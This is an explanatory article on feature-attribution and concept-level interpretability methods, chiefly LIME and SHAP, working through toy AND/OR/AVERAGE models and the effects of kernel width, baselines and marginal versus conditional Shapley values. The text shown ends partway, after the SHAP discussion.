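# LIME, SHAP, Class Activation Maps and Network Dissection, and Their Limits for Understanding a Whole Model

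## What it means to explain a prediction and to explain a model

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how trained models arrive at their outputs. Three of its best-known methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a single prediction. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping (CAM), *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a fourth well-known method, of the same name, which matches the internal parts of an image network with words such as "airplane" or "snow".

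How much either kind of result shows about everything a model has learned depends partly on what we count as understanding.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and returns a score for each class it can assign. Ribeiro and colleagues call the function f and the input x, so f(x) is the probability that x belongs to a given class. An image network usually converts raw scores to probabilities with softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "ski resort", "bedroom" and "kitchen" become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

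The function's weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. Programmers write the overall design but don't choose the individual weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights gradually until the scores on labelled examples are mostly right.

CAM and Network Dissection apply to convolutional networks. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, and slides each filter across the image. At every position, it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products. For example, if a row of four pixels has brightness 0, 0, 1, 1 and a filter has the two weights −1 and +1, sliding the filter along the row gives 0, 1, 0. The filter responds only where dark meets light. A *unit* is one such filter, and its *activation map* is the grid of values it outputs across an image. Filters in later layers take the activation maps of earlier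 layers as their input, so a unit deep in the network can respond to a wheel or a face. In layers without positions, a unit is a single neuron with a single output.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a network trained to sort photographs into 365 classes of scene. The network has a standard design called VGG-16, with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its last convolutional layer has 512 units, each with an activation map of 14 by 14 positions, so a single photograph produces 100,352 values in that layer alone. The network picks the right class for 53.3% of photographs held out from training, compared with 0.27% for random guessing. This accuracy does not show how the network classifies photographs. Bau and colleagues note that networks that differ in their sensitivity to shape and texture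 can all perform well.

### Why the weights do not explain the model

Every part of such a network can be inspected, and for a small enough model, inspection is sufficient. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For example, if a lender's score is 0.7 times income plus 0.3 times savings, that formula fully explains the score. But size alone can make inspection insufficient. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no user can take in a model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if every weight is visible. A deep network adds a second difficulty. Each layer works on the outputs of the one before, and the steps between them are non-linear, so a weight's contribution varies with the input and the other weights.

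In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can follow those lines, but the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how it worked. They argue that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to never lose, while no such short list exists for Go. They argue that object recognition is more like Go because most of what it requires is particular knowledge about the world that no general rule would generate, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns hold them. Engineers had not readily shrunk networks trained on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free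 parameters, and people could not understand even the shrunken versions by reading them.

The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) acknowledges that the main thing known about good weights is that optimisation finds them. It offers slightly more hope for a compact description, citing a result in which researchers could predict up to 95% of a model's weights from the other 5%. This is evidence that the weights are redundant, but only weak evidence that a readable description exists, because 5% of several million weights is still far more than anyone can read.

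*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes researchers as having complete formal knowledge of networks that they still do not understand. The paper's limiting case is a trace of every arithmetic step by which a network computes its output y from an input x. Such a trace can be written for any network and any input, and it is a formal proof that f(x) = y. It is correct as an explanation but almost useless, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

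### Three questions about a model

An explanation has to leave out most of the model's arithmetic, and what it can leave out depends on the question. A *local explanation* answers the question of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. The survey *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) defines it as an explanation that describes the mechanism for an individual instance. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it. A list that also gives each input feature a number for how much it counts towards or against the prediction is a *feature attribution*.

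A *global explanation* describes what the model does over all the inputs of interest. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of the SIR model of epidemics, where a few differential equations with two adjustable rates determine the behaviour of the whole system. Anyone with the equations can work out what would happen if a rate changed. Deep networks seldom allow this kind of explanation, and they have too many possible inputs to check one by one. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are more than 10^362,500 possible photographs. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, any description of a model's behaviour over so many inputs must either omit large parts of it or group inputs together.

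One can also ask what the internal parts of a model represent. This is a *concept-level* question, where a concept is a property people can name, such as a colour, texture, material, part, object or scene. Bau and colleagues distinguish their method, which identifies the pattern a unit responds to, from salience maps, which mark where in an image the evidence for a decision lies. A network trained only with scene labels may still contain a unit that responds to trees. If the label "tree" is right, it describes the unit across many images, so it covers more than a local explanation does. But a list of what the units respond to is not a global explanation, because it leaves out how those responses lead to the outputs.

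| Method | Input needed | Output | Scope | Access to internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One input, and the model's scores for altered copies of it | Weights for a small number of features | Local | None |
| SHAP | One input, and background data to stand in for absent features | One value per feature, plus a base value | Local | None for Kernel SHAP; required for Deep SHAP |
| CAM | One image and one class | A heatmap of the image | Local | Last convolutional layer's activation maps, and the output weights |
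| Network Dissection | A network, and many images with labelled concepts | A concept label and a matching score for each unit | Concept-level | Activation maps of the units |

The scope column is based on what a single run of each method describes. Papers differ in which methods they call local or global. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* classifies feature attributions as local explanations, while *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), a review of statistical challenges in the field, classifies attribution by backpropagation (tracing an output back through the layers) as a global interpretation.

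Sources disagree more substantially about whether local explanations add up to a global one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* states that answering "Why did my loan get rejected?" does not lead to a global understanding of the system. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* says that many local explanations can be generalised into global ones, gradually revealing overall tendencies. Ribeiro and colleagues take an intermediate position. They warn that an explanation that is accurate near one input need not be accurate elsewhere, since features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. They also distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed, but they propose using a selection of explained predictions to support the second kind of trust. These positions are less opposed than they sound, because one rejected loan reveals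 little about a lender's model, while ten thousand explained decisions might reveal a good deal if the explanations are faithful, meaning that they match what the model computes, and the cases cover the inputs that matter.

### Three toy models

It is easier to judge whether those conditions hold for models small enough to write out in full. The three used here each take two binary features, x₁ and x₂, and return a score between 0 and 1.

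| Model | Formula | Input 00 | Input 10 | Input 01 | Input 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AVERAGE | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each row describes a model's behaviour completely, which is impossible for the photograph classifier because it has 10^362,500 possible inputs. The three models' outputs match on 00 and on 11, so a person who saw only those outputs could not tell the models apart. AVERAGE's output is halfway between those of AND and OR on every input.

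Even a complete row does not show how a model works inside. A network could produce the outputs of AND by multiplying the two features, or by adding them and testing whether the total is 2. Both networks always give the same outputs, but on input 10 only the adding network computes an intermediate value of 1.

### What understanding a whole model requires

From here on, understanding a whole model means being able to predict its outputs on new inputs, name what it represents, and say how those representations combine to produce the outputs. Prediction alone is not enough, because in the AND example someone with the row from the table can predict every output without knowing whether the network adds or multiplies. Naming the representations is not enough either. If a scene classifier has units for snow, mountains and trees, we can't tell from that list whether a tree raises or lowers the score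 for "ski resort".

Showing that a model represents trees also requires more than finding a unit that is active whenever trees are in view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representing a property from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the activations must carry information about the property. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance. Third, it must be possible to alter the activations so that the model mistakes an input for one that has the property. A unit that is active alongside trees but has no effect on any output meets only the first condition.

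These requirements can be compared with the same paper's standard for valid explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks. Under that standard, an explanation must have four properties. It must be *model-level*, which means that it explains the network itself and not the surrounding software, such as the procedure that picks words from a language model's output. It must be *ontic*, which means that the things it mentions really exist in the model. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, giving a step-by-step chain from cause to effect without gaps. For example, the law that all metals expand when heated covers a heated rod, but the mechanism is that the rod's atoms vibrate harder and spread apart. Finally, it must be *falsifiable*, which a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), defines as yielding testable predictions.

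Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, for inputs from a given distribution. In the AND example, "It multiplies the features" is behaviourally faithful to the network that adds, but not explanatorily faithful. A model-level explanation need not cover all inputs. It could meet all four conditions for one narrow class of photographs and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unexplained, so in this respect the definition demands less than understanding a whole model does.

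This definition is one proposal among several. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use it to mark the boundaries of a field, without judging the worth of what falls inside or outside. It excludes concept-based interpretability, which they expect may still be useful. The definition also doesn't settle which of two competing explanations is better. *Evaluating Explanations* opens with a case in which two research groups gave apparently valid explanations of the same model with incompatible mechanisms, and recommends further virtues, including simplicity and success on new data. Bau and colleagues define interpretability in the original Network Dissection paper as alignment with concepts that people recognise, which requires no causal chain. For Ribeiro and colleagues, interpretability depends on the audience, since a specialist may be able to read a small Bayesian network while a layperson needs a few weighted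 features.

Lillicrap and Kording proposed a stricter standard, that a useful language for describing trained networks should let a programmer write a powerful network directly, without training it. No such language existed, so they advised studying the learning rules and architecture instead. This is sensible advice for building the next network, but it is less helpful for deciding whether to rely on one already trained, because the same learning rule can produce very different functions from different data.

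Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that how precise an explanation has to be depends on its purpose. A guarantee about a safety-critical system calls for more precision than rough steering. They also acknowledge that the whole enterprise rests on a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. In its weaker form, it holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of such systems. They give no argument that it is true, and the incompressible knowledge about balloons is a reason to doubt it.

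## How LIME explains one prediction

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a small linear model to the scores that the classifier gives to altered copies of one input. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. A simple model that approximates a complex one is called a *surrogate model*, and LIME's surrogate only has to approximate the classifier near the chosen input. Since LIME needs only the classifier's scores, it works on a random forest, a neural network or a commercial model that outsiders can only query.

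### The algorithm

LIME first splits the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text, the parts are the distinct words. In a photograph, they are *super-pixels*, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME then represents the input as a binary vector x′ with one entry for each part, which is 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent. For the original input, every entry is 1.

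LIME then makes altered copies by switching off random subsets of the parts. Each copy has a binary vector z′, with zeros for the missing parts, and LIME converts z′ back into an input z that the classifier can read. For example, the message "cheap flights to Rome" has the vector (1, 1, 1, 1), and (1, 0, 1, 1) becomes "cheap to Rome". For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues turn the super-pixels marked zero grey. The classifier scores every copy, and these queries take most of the running time. In 2016, explaining a prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest with 5,000 copies took less than three seconds on a laptop, while explaining a prediction of the Inception image network took about ten minutes.

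A copy with most of its parts missing has little to do with the original, so LIME weights each copy by its closeness:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a distance between the original and the copy, and σ is the *kernel width*, which sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. An identical copy has a weight of 1, one at distance σ has 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has 0.02.

The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate that minimises the sum of two terms:

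ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the classifier, G is the family of permitted surrogates and g is one member of it. In the 2016 algorithm, g is linear, with one coefficient per part. The loss L is the sum of the squared differences between the classifier's and the surrogate's scores on the copies, each multiplied by that copy's weight. The penalty Ω(g) is zero if g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise, so the explanation includes at most K parts.

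Trying every possible set of K parts would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K parts with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets the coefficients of less useful features to exactly zero. They then compute the final coefficients for those parts by least squares.

The published software differs from this recipe in several ways. For images, it makes 1,000 copies by default, decides whether each super-pixel stays on in each copy by a fair coin flip, and fits all the super-pixels at once by ridge regression, which is least squares with a mild penalty on large coefficients (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). Users usually see the five super-pixels with the largest positive coefficients. Sokol and Flach (2020) point out in *LIMEtree* that the software also uses the square root of the weight in the formula above, so the same σ gives a wider neighbourhood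 in the code than in the paper.

### LIME on the toy models

The toy models AND, OR and AVERAGE are small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the input is 11 and D² is the number of features switched off. With σ at about 1.2, the weights are 1 for 11, 0.5 for 10, 0.5 for 01 and 0.25 for 00. These four copies cover every possibility, so no sampling is needed. The surrogate has a constant term and no penalty.

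Whether x₁ is on or off, the copy with x₂ on has twice the weight of the copy with x₂ off. The two features are therefore uncorrelated, so the least-squares coefficient of x₁ is the weighted average output with x₁ on minus the weighted average with it off.

For AND, the average output with x₁ on is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0)/1.5 = 0.67, and the average with x₁ off is 0, so the coefficient is 0.67 − 0 = 0.67. For OR, the average with x₁ on is 1, and the average with x₁ off is (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0)/0.75 = 0.67, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. By symmetry, x₂ has the same coefficient as x₁ in each model. If all four copies have equal weights, the coefficient is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for AND and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for OR.

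| Kernel width σ | Weight of 10 and 01 | Weight of 00 | AND | OR | AVERAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Infinite | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last three columns give the coefficient of each feature. Changing the kernel width changes the explanation, even for the same model and input. With a very wide kernel, the three models have identical coefficients. With a narrow kernel, OR's coefficients are close to zero. They correctly reflect that turning one feature off while the other stays on leaves the output at 1. But a user could easily conclude that neither feature matters, even though the output depends only on these two features.

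Tan, Tian and Li (2023) prove in *GLIME* that weighting the copies this way is equivalent to weighting them equally but switching each feature on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is 0.67 at σ = 1.2. This explains the pattern. AND's coefficient for x₁ is the probability that x₂ is on, because x₁ only makes a difference when x₂ is also on. OR's coefficient for x₁ is the probability that x₂ is off.

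### The user's choices

Even an exact fit depends on several choices the user makes, often by accepting a default. The division into super-pixels determines which parts of the image LIME can score separately. If one super-pixel contains both a dog's ear and the fence behind it, the two get a single score.

The user also decides how to switch a feature off. Most text classifiers accept a sentence with words missing, but an image classifier needs a colour for every pixel. Sokol and Flach tested the effect of this colour on a photograph that Inception v3 classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. They hid every segment except the one that LIME had ranked highest. When they filled the hidden segments with their own average colours, the probability was still 77%. When they filled them with black, it fell to 9%, and "Siberian husky" became the top class. The two most important segments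 also swapped ranks, because one segment's coefficient was 0.41 with average colours but 0.30 with black, while the other's was 0.33 with both. Average colours can leave outlines visible, and they barely change a nearly uniform segment, so a segment can matter to the classifier and still score close to zero. Black avoids those problems but produces images unlike ordinary photographs.

In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) wrote that they knew of no principled way to choose the kernel width. In one of their examples, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the width determined whether the word counted for or against the prediction. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes tuning the width as especially difficult when there are many features.

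Ribeiro and colleagues kept K constant, though they suggest it could be as large as the user can handle. A small K can hide features that matter. With K = 1, an explanation of AND has to leave out one of two equally important features.

The last choice is which model output the surrogate imitates. Sokol and colleagues (2019) note in *bLIMEy* that LIME fits the probability of a single class, which the user selects. A linear surrogate can give values outside the range 0 to 1. For OR at σ = 1.2, the fitted line gives 1.11 at input 11. An alternative is to fit the logit, the raw score before softmax. Suppose a class has a logit of 4 with two words present, 2 with one and 0 with neither, while the only other class always has a logit of 0. Removing either word lowers the logit by 2, so a linear surrogate fits perfectly. The corresponding probabilities are 0.98, 0.88 and 0.50. The first removal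 lowers the probability by 0.10 and the second by 0.38, so no linear surrogate fits all three values exactly. The logit is easier to fit here, but the probability is closer to what most users want explained.

### What the surrogate cannot express

LIME cannot explain some model behaviour, whatever its settings. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tint runs through the whole image, and no entry in the binary vector represents it. Switching off super-pixels only changes how much of the tinted photograph is visible, so the explanation can highlight some patches but cannot identify the tint.

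Their second limit is that a linear surrogate may not be able to explain a classifier faithfully if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the input. An extreme case is a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two features, x₁ and x₂, is on. If all four combinations are weighted equally, the average output is 0.5 whether x₁ is on or off, and the same is true of x₂. Both coefficients are therefore zero, although changing either feature always flips the output. Sokol and Flach's dog example shows a milder form of the problem. The top two segments had coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3, but revealing the second when the first was already visible raised the probability only from 77% to 81%. The segments largely duplicated each other's evidence, and a sum of separate contributions cannot represent this overlap.

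Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user, which helps with some failures. For example, at σ = 1.2, the surrogate accounts for 80% of the weighted variation in AND's output but only 50% of the variation in OR's, which should make a user more cautious about the second explanation. But as Ribeiro and colleagues warn, "local fidelity does not imply global fidelity", so even a surrogate that fits the copies well may not match the model on other inputs.

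At input 10 in the toy models, only x₁ is present, so LIME can make only two copies, 10 and 00. For OR, turning x₁ off lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its coefficient is 1, and the surrogate fits both copies perfectly at any kernel width. At input 11, the coefficient of x₁ in the same model is 0.33, or 0.02 with a narrow kernel. Each explanation is correct for its own neighbourhood but can't replace the other.

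### What the coefficients converge to

As LIME uses more altered copies, chance affects the coefficients less and they approach fixed values. Researchers have derived these values in a series of papers, starting with models simple enough that the right explanation is already known. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a variant of LIME for tables of numbers. When the model is linear, the limiting coefficients are, as one would hope, proportional to the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each feature. But the factor of proportionality depends on the kernel width, and a poor choice of width can make an important feature's coefficient vanish.

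*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extended the analysis to the default software and to non-linear models. The software divides each numerical feature into bins, normally four, and sets the feature's binary entry to 1 when a copy falls into the same bin as the original. The explanation therefore shows whether having an income between two bounds counted for or against the prediction. In the limit of many copies, the coefficients depend on the input only through the bins that contain it. Two loan applicants whose details fall into the same bins therefore get the same explanation, even if the model scores them differently. A small change that moves an applicant into a different bin can produce a completely different explanation.

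The same paper proves that a feature the model doesn't use has a limiting coefficient of zero, and that if a model is a sum of simpler models, its limiting explanation is the sum of theirs. The toy models illustrate the second result, because AVERAGE is half of AND plus half of OR, and half of 0.67 plus half of 0.33 is 0.5. However, for decision trees and similar models that divide the inputs into boxes, Garreau and von Luxburg found artefacts that could mislead users.

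For images, Garreau and Mardaoui show that with a very wide kernel the coefficient of super-pixel j approaches

2 × (average score when j is on − average score over all copies)

For AND, this is 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5, which matches the bottom row of the table. They also studied a detector that returns 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. If the shape spans p super-pixels, each has a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1). That is 0.5 for two super-pixels but only 0.06 for five, although removing any one of them still changes the output from 1 to 0. The size of a coefficient therefore depends partly on how many super-pixels the segmentation divides the object into, so comparing coefficients between images is risky.

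The theory is less helpful for deciding how many copies to use. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee for images requires a number that grows with the seventh power of the number of super-pixels, multiplied by e^(4/σ²), where σ is the width in the software's convention. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10^27. Far fewer copies can be enough, although the theorem does not guarantee this for a given photograph. In their experiments on handwritten digits, five runs of 1,000 copies came close to the predicted coefficients. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports a similarly good match for a small attention-based text model.

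### Instability between runs

With too few copies, two runs on the same input can give different explanations because each draws its own random subsets. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that LIME is fairly robust to this noise because distant copies get low weights. Later work disputes this, and *Green LIME* (2025) calls instability the most frequent criticism of the method. Tables of numbers have another source of randomness, which Sokol and colleagues traced to the bins. Each bin covers a range of numbers, so the software has to draw one at random each time it rebuilds a copy.

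Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice on one photograph, with 16,384 copies each time. The two explanations had a Jaccard index below 0.4, where 1 means two sets are identical and 0 means they share nothing. Tan and colleagues attributed this instability to the weighting. With 20 super-pixels, a width of 0.25 and Euclidean distance, a copy with half its super-pixels off has a weight of about 10^−70. Almost all copies therefore have a negligible effect on the fit, and the ridge penalty pulls the coefficients towards zero. They instead build the weights into the sampling, so that most copies are close to the original. As the number of copies grows, their method converges to the same explanation as LIME, but it needs far fewer copies.

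LIME is this unstable only in some configurations, depending on the distance measure. Garreau and Mardaoui give cosine distance as the default for images. With it, a copy with half its super-pixels switched off has a weight of about 0.5. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) supports this reading. It reports ten runs on each of 100 images, with the segmentation held fixed. Agreement on the ranking of the top ten super-pixels averaged 0.889 for standard LIME, where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.852 and 0.723 for two modified versions. The test was fairly lenient because it covered only the super-pixels with the largest average coefficients.

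Researchers have proposed many fixes for LIME's problems. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey them in *Which LIME should I trust?* and sort them by the problem they address, including locality, fidelity, stability and running time. They warn that progress on one can make another worse. Using the same random seed each time makes LIME's output repeatable, but Sokol and Flach call this an illusion of stability, because a different seed could still give a different explanation.

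*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) gives users a way to tell how much of an explainer's feature ranking to believe. The method runs the explainer 50 times on the same input, which gives a spread of scores for each feature, and finds the largest k for which the spreads of the top k features stay clearly apart. The order of the features ranked below the top k could be due to chance. The paper tests 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets. With a random forest as the model, LIME always did at least as well as random scores, but on the heart disease data the random scores did equally well for 20% of inputs. SHAP was generally more stable, though LIME matched or beat it on 36% of the heart disease inputs and on none of those from two other datasets.

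Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trace much of the instability to how the image is divided into regions, a step that users seldom question. They explained a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and budgets. The rank correlation between repeated runs was 0.43 with quickshift, LIME's default segmentation method, and 0.79 with SLIC, another standard method. It rose to 0.93 when the regions were boxes around the text, located by text-recognition software. The text boxes also showed that the network was relying on printed identification codes, a known flaw of this dataset that the standard superpixels often obscured. They conclude that segmentation is part of the explanation method.

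Some of the gain probably comes from having fewer regions, since adding finer and finer grids to the text boxes steadily lowered the agreement between runs. A plain grid of 16 cells, which ignores the text, was the most stable division at 0.98. But when Telnoff and colleagues masked regions in order of importance, the network's confidence fell faster with the text boxes than with the grid, so the text boxes better identified what the network relied on.

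## How SHAP divides a prediction among its features

LIME's coefficients depend on a kernel width that users have no principled way to choose. SHAP avoids that choice by using the Shapley value, a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. In SHAP, the players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output. The rule has no settings, but the user still has to choose how to estimate what the model would have returned without a given feature, and that choice can change which features get credit.

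### The Shapley value

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Let v(S) be the profit when the group S comes. Suppose the employees arrive one at a time, and credit each with the change in profit on arrival. An employee's credit depends on who is already there, so the rule averages it over every possible order of arrival. This average is the employee's *Shapley value*. For player i among M players, it is

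φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the members of S, and nobody else, arrive before i. With three players, that share is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one, and 1/3 for the group of two. The second bracket is the change in payoff when i joins S.

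For the toy models at input 11, we use 00 as the *baseline*, so an absent feature has the value 0. The payoff is 0 with neither feature and 1 with both. With x₁ alone, it is the model's output on 10. The two features can be added in only two orders.

| Model | Contribution of x₁ if it joins first | Contribution of x₁ if it joins second | Shapley value of x₁ | Shapley value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
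| AND | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AVERAGE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In AND, the feature that joins second gets all the credit, and in OR, the feature that joins first does. Averaging over the two orders hides this difference, which limits what anyone can infer about a model from its attributions. LIME produced the same tie with an infinitely wide kernel.

Changing the input or the baseline can give the three models different SHAP values. At input 10 with the same baseline, x₁ gets 0 for AND, 1 for OR and 0.5 for AVERAGE. At input 11, if we use each of the four possible inputs as the baseline in turn and average the results, each feature gets 0.375 for AND, 0.125 for OR and 0.25 for AVERAGE. These values differ because the models' average outputs are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, so the amounts to divide between the two features are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5.

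### The uniqueness theorem

Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that consist of a base value plus one number for each feature that is present. LIME's linear surrogates have this form, and so do the explanations from five other methods they review. They then require these explanations to have three properties.

The first property, *local accuracy*, requires the base value and the attributions to add up to the model's output. LIME's surrogate for OR fails this test because it overshot the model's output at input 11. The second, *missingness*, gives zero attribution to any feature absent from the original input, such as a word that a message does not contain. The third, *consistency*, compares two models. If a feature contributes at least as much in the second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution in the second must be at least as large.

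According to Lundberg and Lee's theorem, only Shapley values have all three properties. The older game theory theorem it builds on also requires *symmetry*, meaning that two players who contribute equally to every group get equal credit. Lundberg and Lee claimed that this condition was redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) showed in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that it is not. Their counterexample is a model that multiplies three features, each of which is 1 in the input but almost always 0 in the data. If we always add the features in the same order, the third one gets almost all the credit. This method has the three properties but does not produce Shapley values. The mistake matters little for SHAP, because Shapley values satisfy symmetry, and adding it as a condition makes them unique again.

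A more serious limitation is that the theorem takes as given v, the function that assigns a payoff to every group of features. Most models accept only complete inputs, so a lender's model has no output for "income known, savings unknown" until someone decides how to simulate the missing savings. Sundararajan and Najmi list several incompatible ways researchers have done this. Each produces genuine Shapley values for its own v, but the results can differ greatly. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore call the uniqueness result meaningless as a justification for any one method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) likewise describes the definition of v as often the most consequential choice in this family of methods.

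### Simulating a missing feature

The simplest option is a fixed baseline, as in the toy models, but its meaning can be arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model that takes a person's height, weight and gender. With a baseline of all zeros, a man's gender gets an attribution of −10 if the data codes men as 1, but zero if it codes them as 0, even though the two versions of the model make identical predictions.

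The other common options average over data. *Marginal* Shapley values fill in the missing features from randomly chosen inputs, regardless of the known features:

v(S) = average of f(x_S, Z), with Z drawn from the data for the features outside S

*Conditional* Shapley values draw only from inputs that agree with the known features:

v(S) = average of f(X) over inputs X for which X_S = x_S

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it with the marginal version, which gives the same answer if the features are independent.

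*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a small example to show how much the two can differ. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, and they are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂. The calculation for the input x₁ = x₂ = 1 is as follows.

| Quantity | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| v with neither feature known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
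| v with only x₁ known | 1 | 1 |
| v with only x₂ known | 0.5 | 1 |
| v with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ is known and x₁ is not. The marginal version still draws x₁ as 0 half the time, so the average output stays at 0.5. In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the average output rises to 1. Under that version, the unused feature x₂ therefore contributes 0.5 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, an average of 0.25.

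With this data, the conditional version only runs the model on 00 and 11. AND, OR and AVERAGE give the same outputs as this model on those inputs, so their two features would also get 0.25 each. The marginal version can show that the model ignores x₂, but only because it runs the model on 10 and 01, which never occur in the data.

### Which version is right

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. Height and weight tend to rise together in people, but a user can type in a new height and leave the weight alone. An explanation of the program should describe the effects of such changes, so the missing inputs should keep their usual distribution regardless of the known inputs' values. By this argument, Lundberg and Lee should have defined SHAP with the marginal averages they used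 only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues were partly trying to stop others from replacing this approximation with better estimates of the conditional averages.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object on practical grounds. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes, and it used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional values gave credit to the other seven too. If a law barred a company from using a feature and the company complied, such values could wrongly suggest that it had used the feature.

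Conditional values are also difficult to estimate. If a patient shares no exact measurement with anyone else in the data, knowing any one feature leaves only that patient to average over. The first feature added then gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same attribution, whatever the model does. One remedy is to count near matches as matches. Other remedies are to assume that the data follows a Gaussian distribution, or to train a second network to predict the model's output from partial inputs. Chen, Covert and colleagues point out that the errors of all these methods are hard to measure, because the true conditional averages are unknown except in very simple cases.

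The main objection to marginal values is that they depend on impossible inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can make attributions misleading when features are highly correlated. Training does not force a model to behave sensibly on combinations of values that never occur, so a marginal attribution may partly reflect behaviour that no real case would trigger.

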